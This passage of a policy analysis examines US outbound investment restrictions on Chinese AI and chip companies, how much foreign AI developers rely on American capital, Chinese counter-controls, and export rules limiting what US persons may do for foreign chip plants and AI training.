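Most of that reporting would concern chips. The proposal bans investment in more kinds of chip work than before, including high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors and feeds them data, and the optical components that link machines in data centres. It requires notice of investments in developing or producing any other chip, including testing and assembly.

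If a company is on the Entity List or certain other blacklists, Part 850 already bans chip deals with it that would otherwise only have to be reported. Treasury would add the Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the 2021 defence act, which identifies Chinese companies that the Pentagon considers part of, or helpful to, China's military. A forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern would have the same effect.

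The Pentagon's list includes very large companies such as Tencent, the owner of WeChat and a developer of AI models, which the department added in January 2025. Rhodium Group reports that the trigger would apply if the target "or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries" appears on a list. An American investor might therefore be barred from investing in a small chip-testing company because of an affiliate the investor has never dealt with. The trigger would hardly matter for AI developers, since private investment in them would be illegal whether or not they were listed.

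### The exceptions, and five deals compared

Americans could still buy shares in publicly traded companies. If Treasury also keeps its December 2025 guidance, which extends this exception to newly issued shares, a Chinese AI developer that lists in Hong Kong could keep raising money from American funds. A ban on investing in "any" Chinese AI developer would then cover only private deals, and it would least affect companies close to a stock market listing.

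In one respect the proposal is looser than the present rule. Part 850 has no general minimum, so a $40,000 investment in the Beijing developer with the 4 × 10^25 model is illegal today. Shalal and the Associated Press both report that the new rules would not apply to investments under $50,000. That exemption would help an individual who backs a friend's start-up, but not a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars for computing.

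Investors could still ask for an exemption in the national interest. The proposal would not cover ordinary licensing agreements between American drugmakers and Chinese laboratories, an exclusion that large pharmaceutical companies had pressed for.

The table compares five deals under the current rule and the proposed one. Unless noted otherwise, the buyer is the San Francisco fund, the purchase is private and worth more than $50,000, and the target has no listed end use and is not on any blacklist.

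| Deal | Part 850, in force | Part 851, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a Beijing developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^22 operations | No duty | Banned |
| 8% of the Singapore company, 55% Chinese-owned, with a model of 3 × 10^24 operations | Allowed, with a report within 30 days | Banned |
| Ordinary market purchase of shares in a Hong Kong-listed developer with a model of 4 × 10^25 operations | Allowed | Allowed |
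| Shares in a Chinese maker of ordinary chips that is on the Pentagon's 1260H list | Allowed, with a report | Banned |
| An American at an Abu Dhabi fund votes for the fund to buy into a Chinese maker of ordinary chips | No duty | Allowed, but she must report it |

### Thresholds or a flat ban

Treasury justified the flat ban by saying that two years of rapid advances had raised questions about the efficacy of "regulating or even distinguishing the most advanced models".

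Training compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose that each year they need a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, well below the line for a ban. After a little over four years, it would take less than 10^23, and Americans could invest in the developer of such a model without reporting it.

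In December 2024, soon after Treasury finished Part 850, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which performed about as well as leading American models on many tests. Outside estimates put its training compute at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the amount that triggers the ban. Unless DeepSeek had intended the model for a banned use, an American fund could legally have bought a stake in the company as long as it notified Treasury.

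Treasury could have lowered the compute thresholds, which Part 850 requires it to review periodically. But on the same assumption, it would have to cut the threshold for a ban tenfold about every two years, and each cut would cover more companies doing unremarkable work. Investors would also still depend on figures that only the developer can know. Under a flat ban, they would not have to count computing operations, including those used to train a larger model from which the developer distilled its own.

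The most general defence of the program is that investment brings more than money. Chris Pilkerton, the assistant secretary who oversees the program, told Reuters that a network and supply chain follow an investment, and he thinks export controls would struggle to reach them. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can. Both points support restricting investment in China, but they don't by themselves settle whether a maker of robot vacuum cleaners belongs under the same ban as DeepSeek. Treasury has to rely on its argument about thresholds to settle that.

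That argument applies equally to a domestic halt, which would also need a line between permitted and forbidden training. The flat ban is a poor model for such a halt. Treasury can cut off private investment in every Chinese AI company because it is willing to lose all of that business. Using the same definition at home would outlaw warehouse robots and driving software along with frontier models. To avoid that, the government would have to draw a line and keep moving it.

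The main objection to the proposal is its breadth. Wiley describes it as making "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, which is fair to the overall framework but rather understates the effect on investors in Chinese AI. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expects the rule to "require more substantial compliance programs to manage risk". A fund would have fewer facts to check about each AI company but many more companies to check. It would also have to find out who can direct their management "by contract, or otherwise", which is harder than finding out who owns the shares.

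Treasury would also lose information. The roughly 100 notices it received on chips and AI came from people making legal deals, and officials learned from those notices which Chinese companies Americans were backing and on what terms. If all private AI deals above the floor were illegal, nobody would file routine notices about them.

The best-organised opposition so far is to the proposed ban's biotechnology provisions, which cover drug compounds, brain-computer interfaces and biofuels. John Crowley, who heads the industry group BIO, accepts the security rationale but warns that "we cannot restrict our way to success", according to MichBio's *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council fears that young companies will lose access to discoveries and partners. Treasury concedes that its restrictions could harm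 national security if they damage public health or American businesses. It has asked whether the pharmaceutical part should cover only advanced or frontier technologies, a distinction it has just abandoned for AI.

Rhodium Group has a different objection, that the rules make Americans a liability to the foreign companies that employ them. The Abu Dhabi fund could keep its American committee member if it accepts that she will miss every private AI deal in China and lets her report some of its other investments to Washington. It could instead replace her with a Canadian. European drug companies could invest in Chinese laboratories that are off limits to American ones. Rhodium Group expects Washington to respond to such complaints by pressing its trading partners to adopt matching controls, while Beijing builds up its own outbound restrictions.

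If foreign funds start to avoid Americans, Chinese developers will lose some American judgement and contacts, which is what Treasury wants. Washington will also lose its means of restricting those funds, because the ban on directing deals applies to a foreign fund only through the Americans who work there.

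## How much foreign AI developers depend on US money

Cutting off American investment slows a foreign developer only if it cannot find similar money and help elsewhere. The leading Chinese companies mostly can, since they raise very large sums at home. Most American venture investors had also left China before the Treasury program began. Developers in Europe and Canada have relied on American funds far more, but the program does not apply to them.

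### American investors in Chinese AI, 2015 to 2021

The best baseline is a 2023 study by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Of the 2,299 deals it found, 401 (17%) included American investors. These 167 investors backed 251 Chinese companies.

Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised over the period. American investors contributed less than that, but the researchers could not tell how much less because they did not know what each investor had paid. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counted toward the $40.2 billion.

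Deals that included an American investor were also much larger, averaging about $100 million, compared with roughly $37 million for the rest. This could be because American investors picked companies that were already raising large rounds, or because their reputations drew in other investors.

CSET concluded that Chinese investors were dominant even in those years. Among deals with no American investor, Chinese investors acting alone accounted for 92% of the deals and at least 71% of the value. Americans mostly invested early, with 91% of their deals at the venture stage.

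### Most of the American money left before the rule

US venture investment in Chinese start-ups of all kinds peaked at $17.4 billion in 2018 and fell below $4 billion in 2019, according to Park's article in the newspaper Asia Economy on a joint report by Rhodium Group and the National Committee on US-China Relations. The report attributed the drop to a cooler market for Chinese technology and the political uncertainty of the trade war.

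Much of the earlier money came from American university endowments and pension funds, through Chinese venture firms that invested it in start-ups with offshore holding companies. Founders and investors cashed out when a start-up listed in New York at a high price. KrASIA's *China's entrepreneurship for everyone era ends as state sets agenda* describes how both governments damaged this model. Washington increased its scrutiny of investment in Chinese high technology, and Beijing tightened its data rules, which made New York listings harder.

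By the second quarter of 2023, just before President Biden signed his executive order, Chinese start-ups were raising only about $200 million a quarter in rounds that included an American, according to PitchBook data in InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China*. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* reported in September 2024, more than three months before the Treasury program took effect, that funding from domestic yuan funds had collapsed along with foreign investment.

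The most detailed recent figures for AI come from the private-market data company PitchBook. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) found that deals with at least one foreign investor peaked at 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021. That share fell to 3.7% in 2023 and recovered to 7.1% in 2025, the first year of the Treasury program. For Chinese start-ups generally, the data firm Dealroom put the American share of funding at under 2% in the first quarter of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).

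| Period | What the share measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | Value of Chinese AI deals that included a US investor | 37% | CSET |
| 2018–2021 | Value of Chinese AI venture deals that included any foreign investor, at its peak | 9–10% | Tng and George |
| 2023 | Same | 3.7% | Tng and George |
| First quarter of 2025 | US investors' share of funding for all Chinese start-ups | under 2% | China Innovation Watch |
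| 2025 | Value of Chinese AI venture deals that included any foreign investor | 7.1% | Tng and George |
| January to 12 April 2026 | Same | 21.6% | Tng and George |

The first two rows cannot both be right under the same definitions, since deals with an American investor are a subset of deals with a foreign one. The databases must differ in which deals they include or which investors they count as foreign. Several venture firms with American names invested in China through local partnerships that had their own funds. The best known is Sequoia's Chinese business, which became a separate firm called HongShan. One database may class such a firm as American and another as Chinese.

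The jump in early 2026 rests on very few deals. Foreign investors took part in about eight of the 286 deals that PitchBook recorded (2.9%), worth some $2 billion in total. Rokid, a maker of augmented-reality glasses, raised $2 billion in January, and that round alone could account for nearly all of the total. PitchBook does not report US investors' share separately.

### What the rule itself did

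Nobody appears to have published a study that separates the effect of the Treasury rule from the general slump. That would be difficult, because investors knew about the rule from August 2023, when Biden signed the order, and some had expected restrictions well before that. This leaves no clean baseline to compare with 2025.

The closest research is on the trade war that began in 2018. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compares Chinese industries that were heavily exposed to the trade war with less exposed ones, before and after it began. Independent venture funds invested less in the heavily exposed industries, partly because they saw less chance of selling their stakes successfully later. Government venture funds kept investing at the same rate, which the paper attributes to policy aims. This suggests that Beijing would again use state money to make up for investment lost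 because of a foreign government's actions.

A rough calculation suggests that the rule had little money left to stop. Even if all of the $200 million a quarter in mid-2023 had come from Americans, and the rule had ended it, Chinese start-ups would have lost about $800 million a year across all sectors. DeepSeek alone raised nearly twenty times that amount in its latest round.

The best argument that the outbound investment rule matters is that American investors might have returned to China without it. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), American venture investors put about $124 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025. If 2% of that had gone to Chinese AI companies, they would have received about $2.5 billion, nearly a quarter of the $10.5 billion that PitchBook counted for all Chinese AI venture deals that year. Some Americans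 would probably have wanted to invest after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, as Benchmark's investment in Manus suggests. So the rule may have kept a useful sum out of China, though Chinese investors could have supplied some or all of it instead.

### Who pays for the leading Chinese developers

Some of the strongest Chinese models come from large technology companies that fund the work from their own profits and have little need for venture investors. Examples are Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops Doubao.

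DeepSeek also began with a parent of sorts. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with a quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for the early models. The company took its first outside funding in June 2026, more than $7 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang supplied a controlling share of that money himself. The largest outside backers were Tencent and CATL, the battery maker. (PitchBook lists a $700 million DeepSeek round in August 2025, which is hard to square with this account and is a reminder of how uncertain data on private Chinese deals can be.)

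The second round followed within months. DeepSeek has not announced how much it raised. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. The new investors hold 17.3% through a single partnership, and the round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Those figures imply that it raised roughly 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in earlier reports. The company originally sought 50 billion yuan and doubled its target because demand was strong.

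Tencent and funds backed by CATL again put in the most, about 9.6% of the round each. China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, and an entity under Citic Securities came next with around 7.7% each. Other investors included a carmaker, an appliance maker, two phone companies and several venture firms. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also found some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions in the round.

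DeepSeek's two rounds together raised about as much as all Chinese AI venture deals in 2021, the record year, when PitchBook counted $23.3 billion. Some American money may still be included indirectly, because firms such as IDG Capital have raised dollar funds from foreign institutions in the past. The registration records identify the investing firms but not whose money they manage.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is a more conventional start-up. PitchBook records a $1 billion round in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion and a $700 million round in January 2026 at $10 billion. In May 2026 it was seeking another $1 billion at $18 billion, according to Lazarus (2026) in a Fortune newsletter. That valuation would be a sevenfold rise in a little over two years, most of that time under the Treasury program. The rise might have been faster with American bidders,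 but Moonshot does not appear to have been short of capital.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised $559 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion. MiniMax listed the next day and raised $619 million at nearly the same valuation. Two Chinese AI chip makers listed within the same eight-day period, and the four companies raised $2.4 billion in total. Tng and George attribute the cluster of listings to faster approvals in Hong Kong, a recovery in Chinese share prices and political pressure that steered companies away from New York.

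The Chinese state invests in AI companies and in startups across other sectors. PitchBook counted government-linked investors in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns* reports that such investors joined roughly 16% of funding rounds across all sectors in the first quarter of a recent year, up from less than 5% a decade earlier. Digital Today (2026) reports that China has also launched a national fund of about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $150 billion) for early-stage and "hard tech" companies, including AI companies.

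Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% on a year earlier, according to the Beijing firm Zero2IPO, cited in OODA Loop's *China's AI start-up funding triples to US$16b in first quarter* (2026). PitchBook's total for a slightly longer period is only $9.1 billion, presumably because it counts fewer kinds of deal, but that nearly matches its figure for all of 2025.

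American export rules restrict the advanced chips these companies can buy, so capital is probably not their main constraint. A developer that cannot get enough chips gains less from another billion dollars than one that can. Smaller companies without famous founders are in a weaker position. Early-stage AI deals in China fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, and investors have been concentrating on fewer, larger companies. If the loss of American money hurts anyone in Chinese AI, it probably hurts these smaller start-ups, which are the kind Americans used to back.

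### Why Americans can still buy listed shares

The exception for listed shares allows American funds to buy MiniMax and Zhipu shares in Hong Kong, although the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025.

Passive shareholders give companies little of the personal help that Treasury worries about. A ban on passive investment would also require every index fund and pension plan to investigate the training runs of each Chinese company it holds.

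The exception still helps developers indirectly. Steady American demand raises share prices, so a listed company gives up less ownership when it sells new shares. It also rewards earlier investors. Chen and colleagues found that private Chinese funds pulled back from exposed industries partly because they expected fewer successful exits. American buyers in Hong Kong make those exits easier, which encourages Chinese funds to back more private companies.

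The Congressional Research Service raises a similar question for Congress, whether exceptions for passive investment might help China develop technology with military uses. Treasury already keeps a separate list of Chinese "military-industrial complex" companies whose publicly traded shares Americans may not buy. The COINS Act tells Treasury to assess whether companies on the Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list belong on that list, and will require Americans to sell holdings in companies on it by a deadline that regulations will set, as Egan, Leiter and colleagues explain in *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified*. Zhipu and Tencent are both candidates. If Treasury added them, Americans could no longer buy shares in two important Chinese developers, even if the exception for passive investment stayed the same.

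### Contacts, hiring and credibility

CSET argued that early investors in particular can bring intangible benefits as well as money. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, Emily Weinstein, who co-wrote the CSET study, described an American investor's involvement as a stamp of approval that attracts other investors at home and abroad.

Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) reviewed research on foreign investment in American start-ups and found that it leads to measurable flows of knowledge across borders. They also found that restrictions have costs for the country that imposes them, including less capital for its start-ups and broken ties between its investors and foreign ones. The review does not measure whether American investors bring knowledge to China, though it would be surprising if they never did.

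When Biden announced his order in August 2023, forecasters disagreed about how much these losses would matter. Analysts and investors interviewed for Toh's *US investment curbs deal ‘major blow’ to Chinese startups* expected serious damage. *Chinese tech will lose more than money* (The China Project, 2023) predicted that Chinese start-ups would miss American know-how about as much as the money, but that the investment system as a whole would not suffer too badly because other global funds were waiting to invest.

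The second forecast has held up better for the leading companies. DeepSeek built its reputation before it took any outside money, so it did not need an American fund to vouch for it. Among its current backers, China Mobile can offer customers and data centres, and Tencent can offer distribution through WeChat, but they probably cannot offer a close view of how American laboratories work. An investor with stakes in both American and Chinese developers might know which research directions the best American teams had abandoned, and that knowledge would be hard to get in Hangzhou. Chinese developers can get some of it in other ways, mainly by hiring people who have worked in the United States.

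### Investors from other countries

A Chinese developer that wants foreign capital can also raise it outside the United States. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, invested in Zhipu in 2024. Such investors can replace Americans only as long as their own governments allow it, and few governments restrict outbound investment in AI.

The European Union has not gone beyond reviewing outbound investment. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states examine their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. Egan and colleagues note that the member states' reports were due in June 2026. The recommendation did not stop any deals.

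Britain had no equivalent of the Treasury program at the end of 2025. Its National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review some purchases of foreign companies, but only if the company has activities or customers in Britain, which would leave out most Chinese start-ups. Japan requires advance notice of investment abroad in a few listed industries, such as weapons manufacturing, but AI as such is not on the list. A fund in London or Tokyo could therefore have replaced an American fund that had to give up its place in a Chinese AI company's funding round.

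Washington wants its partners to align their export controls and investment screening with its own, and Rhodium Group points to economic security clauses in recent American trade deals that commit them to do so. Partners might accept matching limits on investment in China, where they share at least some American concerns. The clauses would not obviously help with a US halt on frontier AI, because the partners would have to restrict investment in each other.

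### Beijing's limits on money and technology

American investors now also face restrictions from China. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing planned to require leading technology companies, including top AI start-ups, to get government approval before accepting American capital. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed this. By May, Lazarus described the requirement as already in effect for the Moonshot funding round and expected it to work almost like a ban.

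If so, both governments now restrict American investment in Chinese AI developers. Even if Washington repealed the Treasury program, an American fund would still need Beijing's permission to buy a stake in Moonshot. That requirement is good evidence that Beijing does not consider American capital essential to its leading developers. Beijing may also share Treasury's view that investors transfer information, since an American board member would learn a good deal about how the company trains its models.

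Chinese authorities have also had broader powers since 1 June 2026 to review overseas investments and transfers on national security grounds, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). The rules cover services as well as goods and data, so they can apply to sending technical experts abroad or running a training course there. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks they mainly target Chinese companies and investors who might move sensitive technology out of Beijing's control.

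On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would ban the export of some core AI technology, including large models trained on sensitive national data and agents meant for settings such as national defence. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that other models would face restrictions if they had certain capabilities or more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

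Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters had to begin registering at once, even for exports already under way. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that in most cases control would not mean a ban. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, expected the registration duty to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals too. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open model releases and overseas licensing.

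These controls would also obstruct Chinese founders who tried to qualify for American money by moving their companies abroad. Such founders would have to take the models, the code and at least some engineers with them. Moving a covered model to a server in Singapore would be an export under the draft, and Beijing has intervened in such cases, most visibly by blocking Meta's purchase of Manus. Founders might well break Chinese law by moving their companies outside Treasury's definition of a Chinese company.

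The draft would still let Chinese developers earn money from American users. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster, which says that using a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface would not count as an export. The Treasury program does not cover ordinary purchases either, so American customers can pay DeepSeek for its services however large its models are, and those payments help fund new models. The payments could grow during a US halt if American models stopped improving and Chinese ones did not.

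### Europe, Canada and the Gulf

Outside China the position is almost reversed. According to the OECD, American investors supplied about 56% of venture investment in AI worldwide in 2025. British investors came second with $20.7 billion, a sixth of the American total. Much of the American money stayed in the United States, so these figures do not measure how much European start-ups rely on it, but they do show that if American funds withdrew from Europe, the remaining investors would be much smaller.

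American venture firms led the first three large funding rounds of the French developer Mistral AI: Lightspeed in June 2023 (€105 million), Andreessen Horowitz that December (€385 million) and General Catalyst in June 2024 (€600 million). At the time of the first round, Mistral was a few weeks old and had no product, and few European funds would have invested that much in it. In September 2025, however, the Dutch chip-machinery maker ASML invested €1.3 billion, more than those three rounds had raised in total. American money mattered most when Mistral was young, which fits CSET's account of what early investors provide.

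The Canadian developer Cohere had a more mixed group of backers. Two Canadian firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led its $500 million round in August 2025, and the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce also invested. Without the American companies, Cohere would probably still have raised a lot of money, but it would have lost shareholders that sell it chips or can bring it customers.

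No American investor had to tell Treasury about the Mistral or Cohere deals, and Part 851 would not change that.

Gulf developers need American money least. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia fund their developers largely with state money, and Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has itself invested in OpenAI. They want American chips and expertise more than capital. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42 in 2024, Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of an understanding with Washington. The investment gave the US government some influence over G42. A ban on such investments during a halt would give up that influence and deprive G42 of very little money.

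The largest American spending on frontier AI abroad is by Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funds the research of London-based Google DeepMind from its own revenue rather than venture capital. A rule about buying shares would not affect that funding, because Alphabet already owns DeepMind.

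## What US persons may not do for foreign AI and chip developers

Part 850 lets an American take a job at a Beijing AI developer and accept its shares as pay. The main limit on her work there is section 744.6 of the export rules, which restricts particular activities of US persons. The section does not bar her from working for a Chinese company, and its restrictions do not depend on how powerful an AI model is.

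The section has two branches. The weapons branch covers help that a US person knows may support weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence services. The chip branch, which BIS added in October 2022, covers a few kinds of help to advanced chip plants, mostly Chinese ones, and a US person can violate it without knowing of any link to weapons.

### The weapons branch

The weapons controls date from 1991, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). A November 1994 executive order required BIS to keep them. Congress wrote them into the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and extended them to foreign military-intelligence services. BIS added those services to section 744.6 in January 2021.

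As of August 2026, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, requires a licence to support any of the following.

| What the American would be supporting | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices, from design to repair | Everywhere except a short list of allied countries |
| Missiles, from design to repair | Listed countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |
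| Chemical or biological weapons, from design to repair | Everywhere |
| A complete plant for making the ingredients of chemical weapons | Outside the Australia Group, some 40 governments that coordinate controls on such goods |
| Military-intelligence uses and users | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea |

In the last row, a military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard. For China, the regulations name the Intelligence Bureau of the military's Joint Staff Department. The definition excludes the rest of the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency.

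BIS requires a licence only where no other department controls the activity. An American who helps a foreign army develop or use weapons often needs permission from the State Department, which runs the rules on arms exports. The Energy Department controls help to foreign nuclear power programs, and Treasury's sanctions cover most dealings with countries such as Iran.

### What counts as support

"Support" includes shipping a foreign-made item from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a country, if the American knows it will go to one of the uses or users in the table. Helping someone else do either also counts. This part of the definition leaves out American-made items because the ordinary export rules already cover them.

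Under the broadest part of the definition, an American needs a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that she knows may assist or benefit a listed use or user. BIS gives buying, storing, servicing, financing and negotiating as examples, but the list is not complete. Before 2021 the rule covered only work that would "directly assist" the forbidden activity, as Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains. Someone who arranged a bank loan for a missile factory could then have argued that the loan was not direct assistance, but financing is now one of the listed examples.

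The weapons branch has no exemption for junior staff. Under the Treasury program, the American accountant at the Abu Dhabi fund may check a Chinese developer's books because she has no say over the investment. If she kept the books of a company developing missiles in Abu Dhabi, her lack of authority would not protect her if she knew that her work might benefit the missile project.

### Knowledge, and notices that take its place

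The export rules define knowledge much as Part 850 does. Awareness of a high probability is enough, and officials may infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Under section 744.6, a US person only has to know, in this sense, that her work *may* assist the weapon or the intelligence service.

Much is still open to argument in each case, but BIS can settle the question by notifying US persons that a licence is required because an activity "could involve" support for a use or user in the table. It can do this in a letter to one person or company, or by publishing a notice that applies to everybody. It can also give notice orally, but a written version must follow within two working days. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct an individual notice. US persons who have received no notice must still work out whether the general rule applies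 to them.

BIS can issue a notice that sets a rule for a type of activity, so that the restriction doesn't depend only on what one person knows. It did this for an entire industry in October 2022.

### The chip branch

BIS announced on 7 October 2022 that US persons would need a licence for certain work connected with advanced chip plants. Its legal basis was that such work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction, presumably because weapons designers use powerful computers. Under the notice, officials did not have to show that connection in a particular case. An American who repairs an etching machine at one of these plants in Wuhan needs a licence even if he is certain that its memory chips go into phones.

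The notice applies to plants in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, if the company that owns the plant is also based in one of them. It covers three situations:

- The American knows that a foreign-made item will be used to develop or produce chips at a plant that makes advanced ones. Any item counts, including a spare part.
- The item is on the US list of controlled chip-making goods, and the American does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips.
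- The item is one of a shorter list of especially sensitive machines, software and technology. For these, a licence is needed to send them to an embargoed country whatever the buyer plans to do with them.

Advanced here means, roughly, processors of the 14-nanometre generation or newer, along with the denser kinds of memory chip.

The chip controls on US persons apply to those who authorise a shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, but not to those who arrange transport, prepare financial documents or otherwise carry out someone else's decision.

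### What happened in October 2022

The controls on US persons took effect on 12 October, five days after BIS announced them, and companies acted before seeing how officials would interpret them. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff stationed at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, and paused work on machines already installed there, the Wall Street Journal reported. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving all customers in China until further notice. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly took its American engineers off development work.

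None of these companies appears to have published how many people it withdrew. The best available figure is for people the rules could affect. The Wall Street Journal found from company filings that at least 43 US citizens held senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, nearly all of them as top executives. Many had built their careers in Silicon Valley before moving to China.

US citizens covered by the controls had to choose between their nationality and at least part of their job. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after years at American chip companies, had long been a US citizen. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. People can escape a control based on nationality by giving up that nationality, though few will do so for a job.

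The episode is good evidence that a rule on US persons can work very quickly. Chip-making machines need constant attention from engineers who know them well. Those engineers worked for a small number of firms, which had far more to lose from breaking the rule than from a few weeks of suspended work in Wuhan. The episode is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because YMTC kept making memory chips. The US government also cut off machines and spare parts in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing the engineers.

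Some of the stoppage was precautionary, and BIS soon narrowed the rule. Later in October 2022 it clarified that clerical staff were not affected. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) and a companion rule revised the whole package of chip controls, both taking effect on 17 November 2023. Since then the chip branch has not applied to individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or in one of several dozen friendly countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of it. By then the Netherlands and Japan, the two other leading producers of chip-making machines, had adopted their own export controls.

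The exclusion covers individuals but not companies. Lam Research, itself a US person, still needs a licence for work that falls under the notice, even though its engineers no longer need one personally. In practice, the licence requirement for individuals now falls mostly on Americans employed by Chinese companies, or by companies in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which are on neither of the US government's lists of friendly countries.

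### The May 2025 statement on AI training

Section 744.6 does not mention AI models. The closest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has come to a rule on Americans who help train them is its two-page *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing*, published on 13 May 2025. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The statement describes three activities that may need a licence. Two involve supplying or reassigning American-controlled chips. The third is a US person's support, service or employment, if that person knows it will be used for, or may assist, training AI models for a party based in one of those countries.

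The sentence that introduces the list limits all three items to cases where the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without that limit, the third item would bar Americans from nearly every technical job at a Chinese AI company. The American has to know both whom the training is for and what the model will be used for.

This condition is easy to leave out. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) includes it when summarising the statement but omits it from the closing forecast of tougher enforcement, where the test is only knowledge that a service may assist the training of models for parties in China.

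The export rule depends on a model's purpose, not its size. An American could lead the largest training run in China, at 10^27 operations, for a company that sells shopping and office software, and she would not need a licence if she had no reason to think the model was destined for a weapons program or military intelligence. An American who trained a tiny model to predict how a Chinese missile behaves in flight would need one, even if the training used less computation than a university course project. Part 850, by contrast, does take into account how much computation was used to train a model. The export rule's focus on purpose is sensible for keeping Americans out of weapons work, but purpose is the wrong variable for anybody worried about the most capable systems as such.

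The statement covers training "for or on behalf of" a party based in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the computers are. It therefore applies to a Beijing company's training run in a rented Norwegian data centre, but not to a French company's run in the same building. The weapons branch would cover the French run if the company were designing a biological weapon.

The statement did not formally change anyone's legal duties, because it is guidance, and the weapons branch already covered any employment that an American knows may assist a listed use. WilmerHale argues, however, that this guidance and two documents issued with it "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters. On the broadest version of that argument, every American at a Chinese AI laboratory now has the required knowledge, because BIS has told the public that AI training may help the military. The argument has some force, since Beijing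 has for years pressed private technology companies to share their advances with the armed forces.

The broad reading probably goes too far, because the definition of knowledge requires high probability, not just a potential use. If BIS had wanted to cover all training for Chinese companies, it could more simply have issued a notice like the one of October 2022, but as of August 2026 the section contained no such notice about AI training. On a more modest reading, the statement makes it harder to plead ignorance. An American who sees signs of military-intelligence work at her company and decides not to ask about it can no longer claim she never imagined an AI model could be relevant.

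BIS has also warned that it may put foreign companies, including those that employ US persons, on the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Tuning a chatbot

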